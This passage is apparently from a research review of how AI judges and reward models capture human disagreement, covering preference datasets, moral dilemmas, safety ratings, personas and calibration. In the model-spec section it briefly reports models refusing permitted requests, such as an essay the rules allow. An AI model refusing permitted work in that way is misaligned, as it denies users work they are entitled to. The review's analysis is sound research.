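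| Reward model | Detection score, MultiPref | Detection score, HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance model | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over the five scores | – | 0.648 |

The new model predicted which answer raters preferred as accurately as the best Bradley–Terry model, at 66.4 percent on MultiPref and 68.4 percent on HelpSteer2. The earlier model, which learned only from which answer won, was much less accurate. Predicting disagreement therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but the detection scores are modest. Given one divisive pair of answers and one other pair from HelpSteer2, the classifier would rank the divisive pair as more divisive about 65 percent of the time.

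The predicted variance also includes some uncertainty that comes from the judge model rather than from rater disagreement. Suppose all raters prefer A on one pair and all prefer B on another, but the model can't tell the two pairs apart. To minimise its error, it must predict an even split for both, just as it would for a pair that divides raters evenly.

Zhang and colleagues used the classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge. They averaged its predictions over answers from five leading models and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. On 21 of these, some answers complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. On six of those, one model asked for clarification, and it lost on five of them. The classifier found some questionable test items, but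 without a random sample of prompts for comparison, it is hard to say how much better it did than chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such items from general benchmarks.

### Spread in the judge's own probabilities

The mean-and-variance model learned about disagreement from human labels. Wang and colleagues tested whether the answer-token probabilities of a judge without such training already contain this information. They computed the rank correlation across items between the standard deviation of the judge's distribution and the standard deviation of the human judgments.

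The study used 961 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench that had more than one human judgment. The AI judge either scored each answer alone, scored both together, or chose between them, with or without written reasoning.

| Judging method | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored each answer alone | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
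| Scored both together | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Chose between them | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Apart from the two values near zero, the correlations lie between 0.14 and 0.27, similar to those Inoshita and colleagues found for emotions. The correlations here probably understate the real relationship, because the published totals imply an average of only about 2.6 human judgments per comparison, which gives a very rough measure of how much people disagree.

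Llama's failure when choosing between answers may come from its sensitivity to their order. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a judge that always prefers the first answer would split evenly on every pair, whatever people think of the answers. Order shifted Llama's verdicts in these comparisons four to six times as much as it shifted GPT-4o's.

They also compared the judges with human ratings of 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers on five qualities, this time without written reasoning.

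| Quality | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The average spread was similar for all five qualities, among both people and judges, so a lack of disagreement doesn't explain the near-zero results for complexity and verbosity. An answer whose facts are hard to check may make both judges and people unsure, while ratings of length may depend on each person's idea of how long an answer should be. That would be a serious limitation, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study. But rating how wordy an answer is differs from saying whether one likes its wordiness, so the two results are only loosely connected.

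On a third dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found no correlation between the judges' spread and human disagreement. The order of the answers again strongly influenced both judges.

If raters form two camps, the score distribution of a judge that matches them should have two humps. GPT-4o's distributions on a nine-point scale almost never had two clear humps. On average, adding about 1 percent or less to the total probability was enough to leave a single hump. On a 99-point scale, the distributions had many humps, but mostly because GPT-4o gave multiples of five higher probability. Its spread looks more like uncertainty about the exact score than two opposing views of an answer.

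### What reasoning does to the spread

On MT-Bench too, judges put more of their probability on the verdict their reasoning supported when they wrote that reasoning out first. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the average standard deviation, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.114 without reasoning to 0.012 with it. For Llama, it fell from 0.331 to 0.186.

The variance of a score S over all the chains of reasoning C that a judge might write has two parts:

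Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C])

The term E[Var(S | C)] is the average uncertainty left at the end of a chain, and Var(E[S | C]) is how much the conclusions vary from chain to chain. Wang and colleagues generated one chain per item, always choosing the most likely token, and read the probabilities at its end. Their measurements therefore leave out the variation between chains, which repeated sampling would include.

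A narrower distribution of AI judgments can still rank items by how much they divide people. With reasoning, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's choices between answers fell by about nine tenths, but its correlation with human disagreement fell only from 0.27 to 0.19. Reasoning therefore distorts the proportions more than the ranking. A pair with a vote share of 99 percent may still be more disputed than one with 99.9 percent, but neither share predicts well how people will vote.

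### Why the mean still beats the likeliest score

A judge's mean score is more accurate than its most likely score, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the spread of its scores reflects human opinion, because there is a simpler explanation.

Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 8 for both, so comparing those scores gives a tie. The mean scores are 7.6 and 7.9, so the second answer ranks higher by mean. The mean is a finer-grained score, so it can break ties even if the judge's probabilities are unrelated to disagreement among people.

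Ties explain nearly all of the mean score's advantage over the most likely score. When GPT-4o scored answers on a nine-point scale without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17 percent of the pairs in RewardBench. A tie earns half a point, while the mean picked the right answer on 72 percent of those pairs. The expected gain is therefore 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. For Llama, the expected gain was 6.7 points and the actual gain was 7.1. On pairs without ties, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

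The accuracy tests also contained little human disagreement. RewardBench has one correct answer per pair, and for MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on comparisons where the human judgments were unanimous. They included disputed comparisons when they measured squared error against the average human judgment. GPT-4o's error was 0.097 using its mean score and 0.145 using its most likely score. But the mean can show a slight preference, which gives a smaller error than picking an outright winner when people are divided.

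Using the whole distribution brought the judges closer to the human ratings on HelpSteer2 as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance from the human distribution of helpfulness scores was 0.188 for GPT-4o's full distribution and 0.218 for its most likely score alone. The distance also fell for complexity, from 0.211 to 0.199, even though the judge's spread on that quality was unrelated to human disagreement. Adding some spread to every answer can reduce the average distance, as higher temperatures did for emotion labels.

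Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse mean, which lowers an answer's score when the judge thinks it might be much worse than average. From each score distribution X, it subtracts

σ₋(X) = √E[max(E[X] − X, 0)²]

The penalty is like a standard deviation that counts only scores below the mean. An answer that is equally likely to deserve a 5 or a 9 has a mean of 7 and a penalty of about 1.4, so it ranks below an answer that certainly deserves a 7. The effect on accuracy was small. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.0 to 88.4 percent on RewardBench and from 83.2 to 83.4 percent on MT-Bench. Llama's rose from 79.3 to 79.9 percent on RewardBench but fell from 81.5 to 81.4 percent on MT-Bench.

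These results concern choosing between existing answers. Wang and colleagues did not test how any of their methods would affect a model trained on the resulting rewards. In training, penalties for spread have a different purpose.

### Open-ended answers with 25 ratings each

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto, and had 25 people compare the answers in each of 500 pairs. They then measured how well scores from reward models and LLM judges correlated with the average human rating, and whether the correlation was lower on items that raters disagreed on.

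For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.434 on all 750 answers and 0.367 on the 16 percent that divided people most. A difference of this size could be due to chance, since the disputed group had only about 120 answers. The correlation was 0.157 on the 30 most disputed answers, but 30 answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

The results for pairs are clearer. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.239 with the average human preference on all 500 pairs. When Jiang and colleagues removed the fifth of pairs on which people agreed most, the correlation fell to 0.054, so the scores were almost useless for predicting the average preference on the remaining 400.

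Some of this decline would occur even if the judge made errors of the same size on every pair. When people split almost evenly between two answers, their average preference is close to zero, so disputed pairs have similar averages, which leaves less variation for the judge to predict. If the spread of average preferences fell by half and the judge's errors stayed the same, a correlation of 0.239 would drop to about 0.12.

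Jiang and colleagues used average ratings because reward models give each answer a single score. In their view, two answers that people like equally on average should receive similar rewards, even if they appeal to different people. Their study therefore tests whether judges predict average opinion less well when people disagree, not whether a judge's own votes become more divided on those items.

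Jiang and colleagues' paper is better known for claiming that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, partly because answers to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt also exceeded 0.8. The original answers exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remained.

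The re-examination also disputes that metaphors about time form two clusters and that greater diversity requires changes to training. Its stated scope covers only these three claims about the models' outputs. It doesn't include the human ratings, so it neither confirms nor weakens the finding that judges predict average opinion less well on disputed items.

However, one criticism from Schaeffer and colleagues suggests a useful check on that finding. They object that the original study had no human answers to compare with the models' answers for diversity. The rating study similarly needs a human benchmark for accuracy on disputed pairs. With 25 ratings per pair, researchers could compare one person's preference with the average of the other 24 and see whether people's correlations fall as sharply as GPT-4o's.

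## Moral dilemmas and safety ratings: disagreement over values

The studies of sentences, emotions and chat answers mostly measured disagreement about meaning, mood or style. An AI judge could match human disagreement on all of these and still miss value conflicts, where people weigh the same considerations differently. Moral dilemmas and safety ratings are better places to look for these conflicts, although they contain plenty of ambiguity too.

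### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI verdicts on dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster, for example, had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Language models learn from Reddit and may remember the verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story and kept only the 7.2 percent of posts that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma.

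Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The table gives the average distance between the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the share of AI verdicts that were "acceptable".

| Source of the AI verdicts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel of ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
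| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Prompts with a sampled age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Prompts with age, gender and politics inferred from real users | 0.33 | 0.27 |

These distances are large. The dilemmas range evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, so a judge would be off by about 0.25 on average if it always reported a 50–50 split or always voted unanimously for the majority side. The panel and the best single models did only slightly better than this.

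The models' votes were close to people's on dilemmas where at least 90 percent of people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the distance between them rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. If people split 50–50, a distance of 0.34 means the model's votes split 84 to 16. The majority in these lopsided votes usually chose "acceptable".

Any judge whose votes are nearly unanimous will show some increase, because a unanimous vote is further from a 50–50 split than from a 95–5 one. The result therefore shows that the models' votes spread far too little on disputed dilemmas, but not whether they spread somewhat more on those than on clear ones, which would be enough to flag disputed cases for review.

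People and models also had slightly different tasks. The commenters read the original post, could see each other's comments, and said whether the poster was in the wrong. The models read a retelling and said whether the behaviour was acceptable. Commenters may have filled gaps in a story with different assumptions, so they didn't always disagree because their values conflicted.

### The values behind the verdicts

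Russo and colleagues used a classifier to extract the values mentioned in each written justification, then grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Models mentioned well-being about five times as often as people did, while people more often mentioned inclusivity, convenience and communication.

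The prompt may explain part of this difference, since it instructed the models to be impartial moral evaluators and to give a concise explanation, while Reddit users wrote whatever they liked. Verdicts can also differ even when they draw on a narrow set of values, since two people can both appeal to autonomy and reach opposite conclusions.

An experiment provides better evidence that the values matter. Before each run, the researchers drew a few values at random, favouring those that people often mention for that kind of dilemma, and told the model to judge by them. The average distance between the model's judgments and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and the share of mentions that went to the top ten values fell to 51.3 percent. Profiles built from six broad moral concerns, such as care and fairness, brought no improvement, so the specific values seem to have made the difference.

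On the most disputed dilemmas, the reported distance fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which is hard to believe. If people split 50–50 and a model gave each verdict with probability one half, its vote share over 32 runs would still differ from the human share by about 0.07 on average, by chance alone. A distance of 0.05 would require about 64 runs, twice the average number. The profiles also drew on human comments from the same dataset, so the method still needs a test on dilemmas that weren't used to build them.

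### Safety ratings and who gives them

Few of the Reddit commenters stated their age or gender, so the Reddit data can't show much about whether different kinds of people reach different verdicts. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings collected to study this question. In one part, 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about possible problems, and a single "yes" made their overall rating "unsafe". The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing. About 60 percent of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

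Agreement varied between ethnic groups, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when agreement was measured by the average share of raters who chose the most popular answer. These measures can conflict because a group that calls nearly everything safe has a large majority on most items but may still disagree about which few are unsafe.

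The largest gap was between the crowd and the company's safety experts, who disagreed on 34 percent of conversations. On 30 percent of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and most of the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4 percent. Random mistakes are unlikely to be this lopsided, so the experts probably applied a stricter standard. An AI judge that matched the experts perfectly would misrepresent the crowd, and no one could tell this from its vote shares.

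Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the standards the DICES raters had applied. They had a language model list the features of each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts "unsafe" whenever certain features occur together. As a check, they had GPT-4o label another dataset with instructions to treat either weapons or drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference.

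Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked friendly questions about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these objections to the safety policy, which is ambiguous about whether such replies are good enough.

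They also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters more often accepted it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters objected but raters with less education did not. The researchers present these differences as value pluralism.

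But both analyses include changing the subject, one as a gap in the policy and the other as a difference in values. The fitted rules show which replies people object to, but not whether they would still object under a clearer policy. Oesterling and colleagues warn that the two causes are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Some of the group rules may also be due to chance. With only 350 conversations, even random groups would probably differ in a few rules, and a comparison with such groups would show how many to expect. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to distinguish sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

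### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

If disagreement follows group membership, a developer might try to reproduce it by telling a model to answer as a member of each group. In Russo and colleagues' study, such personas did no better than the plain GPT models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested personas in more detail with 23 open models. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate 7,210 texts were on a five-point scale. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings given by people of a particular gender, age, ethnicity or education level.

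Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a persona improved the match for base models, which had learned only to continue text. It had almost no average effect on chat models, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The losses were largest for offensiveness. Telling a chat model to answer as a Black rater reduced its match with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving 30 percent of the probability one step in the wrong direction.

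The next table shows why the offensiveness personas failed. For each group, it compares how far the group's average rating was from the overall human average with how far the persona moved the chat models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Actual difference from the average | Shift caused by the persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
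| Asian raters | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average person did, but models given a female persona rated them as more offensive. For Black raters, the models shifted their ratings in the right direction but too far. The match got worse because the chat models' offensiveness ratings were apparently already too high, so any upward shift moved them further from people's. Their politeness ratings started too low, so upward shifts brought them closer to people's, even though only 5 of the 11 politeness personas moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Adding a persona can therefore improve the match by correcting a general bias, without capturing anything about the group.

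The study also shows that more spread doesn't guarantee a better match. On a scale from 0 (all the probability on one rating) to 1 (probability spread evenly across the ratings), the base models averaged 0.919 and the chat models 0.274. Without personas, the chat models were still closer to people. The estimates of human disagreement are rough, though, since each text had only about six ratings in total, and often just one or two from a particular ethnic group.

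Other persona studies give mixed results. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had a small Gemma model rate the safety of images and compared its rankings with those of demographic groups. The rank correlation was 0.024 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. The improvement was small and inconsistent, and the match remained poor. In *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (2025), personas increased agreement with some groups about which texts were sexist and reduced it with others.

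*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no consistent bias towards any demographic group, contrary to Occhipinti and colleagues. The best predictor of whether a model disagreed with a human rater was how much the raters disagreed with each other. This is partly unavoidable, because any answer will contradict some raters when they are split. None of these results comes from DICES, which Occhipinti and colleagues left out because its scale and age groups didn't fit their design.

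### Disagreement between models as a test of written rules

Disagreement between models may be more useful for finding conflicts in written rules than for representing people. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and the principles in a document can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 user requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement.

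The researchers then had three AI judges decide, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published rules. All five answers broke the rules or were doubtful for 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests and 5.1 percent of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the share rose from 0.7 percent at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7 percent at the highest.

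Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that these shared failures point to faults in the rules, because if five quite different answers all break them, perhaps no answer could comply. But failures of every kind were more common on the disputed requests. At least one answer failed on 82.1 percent of them, compared with 23.9 percent of the random requests. Among requests with at least one failure, all five answers failed on 6.2 percent in the disputed sample and 4.6 percent in the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. The counts show that disagreement can be used to find requests where models have trouble following the rules, but the evidence that the rules are at fault comes mainly from the individual examples.

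Some of the examples are convincing. The rules require models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid causing harm. When a user requests risky information that has a plausible research use, a model breaks one of these rules whether it helps or refuses. In another example, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both broke the rule to be objective.

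The three AI judges often disagreed about what the rules require. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1 percent of answers, compared with 35.5 percent for o3 and 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When a chatbot declined to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang and emojis, Gemini accepted the refusal as serving the user's interests, but Claude objected that the family had a right to adapt its own story.

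Agreement between models doesn't show that the rules are clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the rules, models should present any point of view on request.

The study collected no human ratings, so it can't show that people would divide on the same requests. Models may disagree because their developers trained them differently. Claude models, for instance, tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's favoured efficiency. People might overwhelmingly prefer one answer to a request that divides the models, or split over a request on which all twelve models agree. Clearer wording can also increase agreement about what a rule requires, as a better codebook did for Nakamura and colleagues' coders, but people who agree completely about that can still disagree about whether the rule is right.

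### Similar descriptions, different verdicts

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate which attributes judges see in two answers from how much weight they give those attributes. In the study, 21 AI judges chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs from 17 datasets. In separate prompts, they judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy.

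The researchers then looked at the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges chose the less popular answer. They also had seven people judge 23 selected pairs, 21 of which had divided the models.

| Pairs compared | Agreement on the better answer | Agreement on attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs, AI judges | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| Disputed pairs, AI judges | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 21 disputed pairs, people | 57.6% | 92.8% |

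In one pair of home-workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 preferred the second. All 19 agreed that the second plan was more specific, and 18 found the first more insightful (the other judge's answer depended on the order of the plans). Judges could therefore choose different plans without misreading either one, depending on how much weight they gave to insight and specificity. A value conflict or a difference in taste would produce this pattern.

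To estimate the priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's choices from its attribute answers:

P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·d))

Here d records which answer has more of each attribute, w contains the judge's weight for each attribute, and b is a constant. When the researchers fitted the weights separately on two halves of the data, each judge's two sets of weights were very similar, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.91. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. It was about the same, 0.58, when the formula used the majority's attribute answers for every judge.

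Those results suggest that different weights explain much of the disagreement, but the headline comparison exaggerates how much. The low agreement on verdicts follows from the choice of pairs. If 21 judges split between 14 to 7 and 11 to 10, two randomly chosen judges must agree 48 to 53 percent of the time. Agreement on attributes had no such limit. The human pairs have a similar problem, because the researchers picked pairs with easily visible differences and asked about only two or three attributes of each. People also gave their overall verdict first, which may have influenced their later answers.

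The attribute figures for AI judges also leave out most of the uncertain answers. Cao and colleagues counted an attribute only if each judge's answer stayed the same when the order of the two responses changed. On the disputed pairs, this kept 18.7 percent of the possible comparisons. The judges gave their overall verdicts only once, with no such filter. When the researchers used single answers for both verdicts and attributes, on the full collection and without the two weakest judges, agreement was 76.7 percent on verdicts and 76.5 percent on attributes, so attributes no longer had an advantage.

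Many of the 87 attributes, such as depth, detail and elaboration, also overlap, so one obvious difference in length can count as agreement many times. Agreement was lower on some attributes that matter more. When judges chose opposite winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time and about the correctness of the final answer 66.0 percent. On those pairs, the judges may share priorities but disagree about the facts.

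The fitted weights can't fully separate the two causes either. If a judge gives accuracy a lot of weight but often misjudges it, its choices will fit poorly with the majority's view of accuracy, and the formula will give accuracy a low fitted weight. Still, when two judges agreed on every attribute that both had answered consistently, and there were at least 20 such attributes, they chose different winners in 14.5 percent of comparisons. Different weights are a natural explanation for those cases, although an attribute missing from the comparison could also have decided them.

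### A test for value conflict

To separate value conflict from ambiguity, a test has to vary what raters know and follow the same raters over time. Researchers would collect each person's verdicts, then ask again a few weeks later. They would also give some raters, chosen at random, a clarified version that supplies missing facts and defines vague terms. The clarification must not specify which consideration should win, because raters would then agree by following the instruction, which would hide their disagreement about values.

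Asking twice shows how much of a split comes from stable differences between people. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i calls a reply unsafe, and let p be the average across people. Then

p(1−p) = average of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total disagreement. The average on the right measures how inconsistent individuals are, and the variance measures how much they differ from each other. If p is 0.6, two randomly chosen people disagree 48 percent of the time. If this is because everyone wavers, people would also contradict themselves 48 percent of the time. If it is because 60 percent always say "unsafe" and 40 percent never do, nobody would contradict themselves. If people contradict themselves 25 percent of the time, stable differences account for (48 − 25)/48, or about half of the disagreement. Raters who remember their earlier answers will make this share look too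 large.

Stable answers and group patterns are stronger evidence of a value conflict together than separately, because each can have another cause. The DICES raters who mistakenly judged the user's words would probably have done so again, and groups may understand slang differently.

| Cause of disagreement | After clarification | When the same people answer again | Across groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
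| Carelessness | changes little | answers often change | no stable pattern |
| Misunderstood task | mostly disappears | answers repeat | usually no pattern |
| Ambiguous text or rule | shrinks | answers may repeat | may follow differences in language or experience |
| Value conflict | mostly remains | answers repeat | follows people with similar priorities |

Researchers could group raters by their verdicts on half of the items, rather than by demographics, and test whether the groups also disagree on the other half. If they do, and clarifying the items doesn't remove the disagreement, a single average reward would hide the groups' different aims. DICES is a useful starting point because the same people rated every conversation, but it would need second ratings and clarified versions of the conversations.

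Researchers could run the same test on AI judges. If a judge's votes are split only because a story is vague, they should become more unanimous once the missing facts are added. The votes would detect value conflict only if they stayed divided on the items where people's stable disagreement remains.

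## Judges fitted to human votes

Few of the judges described so far were trained on records of how people disagree. Models that were, such as the fine-tuned emotion and hate-speech classifiers and the mean-and-variance reward models, usually tracked disagreement better. Developers can use human votes to retrain a judge, to correct its vote counts after sampling, or to adjust its internal calculations. This usually helps most on the task the votes came from.

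### Learning a proportion from single votes

In *Judging with Confidence*, Zhuohang Li, Xiaowei Li and colleagues (2025) retrained two small chat models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, to read two answers and write the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the second. They compared two ways to allocate 50,000 votes: ten on each of 5,000 pairs of answers, or one on each of 50,000.

When each pair of answers has ten votes, the share of votes for the second answer can serve as the training target. If seven of the ten votes favour the second answer, the model is trained to write 0.7. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example text.

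A single vote reveals little about the split on its pair, so for the 50,000 pairs the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model wrote a probability p, and its reward depended on the vote y, which was 1 if the voter preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the second answer. A model that writes 1 gets a reward of 1 from those voters and 0 from the rest, an average of 0.70. A model that writes 0.7 gets 0.91 from the first group and 0.51 from the second, an average of 0.79. If the true share is s and the model writes p, the expected reward is 1 − s(1−s) − (p−s)², which is highest when p equals s. The model never sees the split on any pair, but over many similar pairs it gets the most reward by reporting the share of votes for the second answer. Statisticians call this squared penalty the Brier score. The researchers also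 tried a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

The table gives the mean squared difference between each judge's probability and the vote share on 1,000 new pairs with ten votes each.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote share over 30 samples | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Answer-token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Answer-token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
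| Fine-tuning, ten votes per pair | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Logarithmic reward, one vote per pair | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Brier reward, one vote per pair | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward gave the best match for both models, but the errors were still large. A mean squared error of 0.076 means the predicted vote share was typically off by about 0.28. Chance variation among ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076.

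Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved most of the improvement, and on Gemma it did better than fine-tuning on ten votes per pair. Much of the original error was therefore overconfidence. Training with the Brier reward also changed which answers the judges favoured, which temperature scaling can't do. Gemma's agreement with the majority rose from 81 to 87 percent, and Qwen's from 74 to 86 percent.

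Zhuohang Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget of votes is more useful when each vote covers a new pair. That is plausible, because a model can learn more from 50,000 different examples than from 5,000. But the comparison also changed the training method. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the Brier reward gives credit for a number close to the target. Using the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each would show how much of the gain came from the data.

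A more serious problem is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than people, because few datasets have enough human raters per pair. The model voted with a random persona each time, and personas often misrepresent the groups they describe. The results show that a judge can learn another model's vote distribution. The only test against people used 1,000 pairs with three human labels each, and checked only how often judges matched the majority label. Gemma matched it 73.2 percent of the time, Qwen 73.0 percent and GPT-4 66.5 percent. The study doesn't test whether the new probabilities match how human votes split.

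Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. This sensitivity can make a judge's verdicts vary for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. When the researchers swapped the two answers, Qwen kept its verdict in 50 percent of cases before training and in 90 percent after training with the Brier reward. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which probably explains much of this gain.

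### Correcting the counts after sampling

*Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) corrects a judge's vote counts without changing the judge. Each judge compared two answers several times, reasoning in writing each time, and could vote for A, B or a tie. The raw share of ties means little because it varies between similar prompts. On 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equal, Gemini 2.5 Flash voted for a tie between 12 and 38 percent of the time, depending on which of three similar prompts it was given.

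From n votes, the method computes a margin s and a measure of ties t:

s = ½ log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

t = log((ties + 1) / (n + 1))

A majority vote treats 5 to 4 and 9 to 0 alike, but the margin s is 0.09 for 5 to 4 and 1.15 for 9 to 0. The method then makes the probabilities of the three labels proportional to

A: e^(βs), B: e^(−βs), tie: e^(η + γt)

The method fits the numbers β, η and γ to a set of labelled items. A large β means that even a narrow margin is good evidence of a winner, while η and γ correct for a judge that declares ties too rarely or too often. The method names an answer the winner if its probability of winning exceeds one half, and otherwise declares a tie. This rule minimises the expected error when picking the wrong winner counts twice as much as confusing a winner with a tie.

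Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted the three numbers on 5 percent of each dataset, typically 50 to 100 items, and found that larger sets barely helped. The table shows accuracy with 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column follows from the share of ties in each dataset.

| Task | Majority vote | Corrected counts | Always answering "tie" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 42.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% |
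| Mathematics | 63.5% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
| Safety | 63.0% | 72.3% | 49.8% |
| Chinese–English translation | 53.9% | 60.7% | 18.3% |
| English–German translation | 46.7% | 51.6% | 23.7% |

On factuality, the majority vote declared a tie on only about 6 percent of pairs, although 53 percent were ties. The correction helped mostly by predicting more ties, since it was only slightly more accurate than always answering "tie". The votes contributed much more on the other tasks. On Chinese–English translation, the researchers also left out one human rater at a time and compared both that rater and the judge with the majority of the remaining raters. The corrected judge did better than seven of the eight raters.

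These tests use one correct label per pair, so they don't show a match with the split among human raters. In RewardBench 2's factuality, mathematics and safety tasks, a tie means that both answers are acceptable or both are unacceptable, which involves no disagreement. But the formula produces a probability for each label, so a developer could fit it to every rater's label instead of the consensus. Like the correction curves for emotion labels, the fitted formula would still give the same probabilities to items with the same vote counts.

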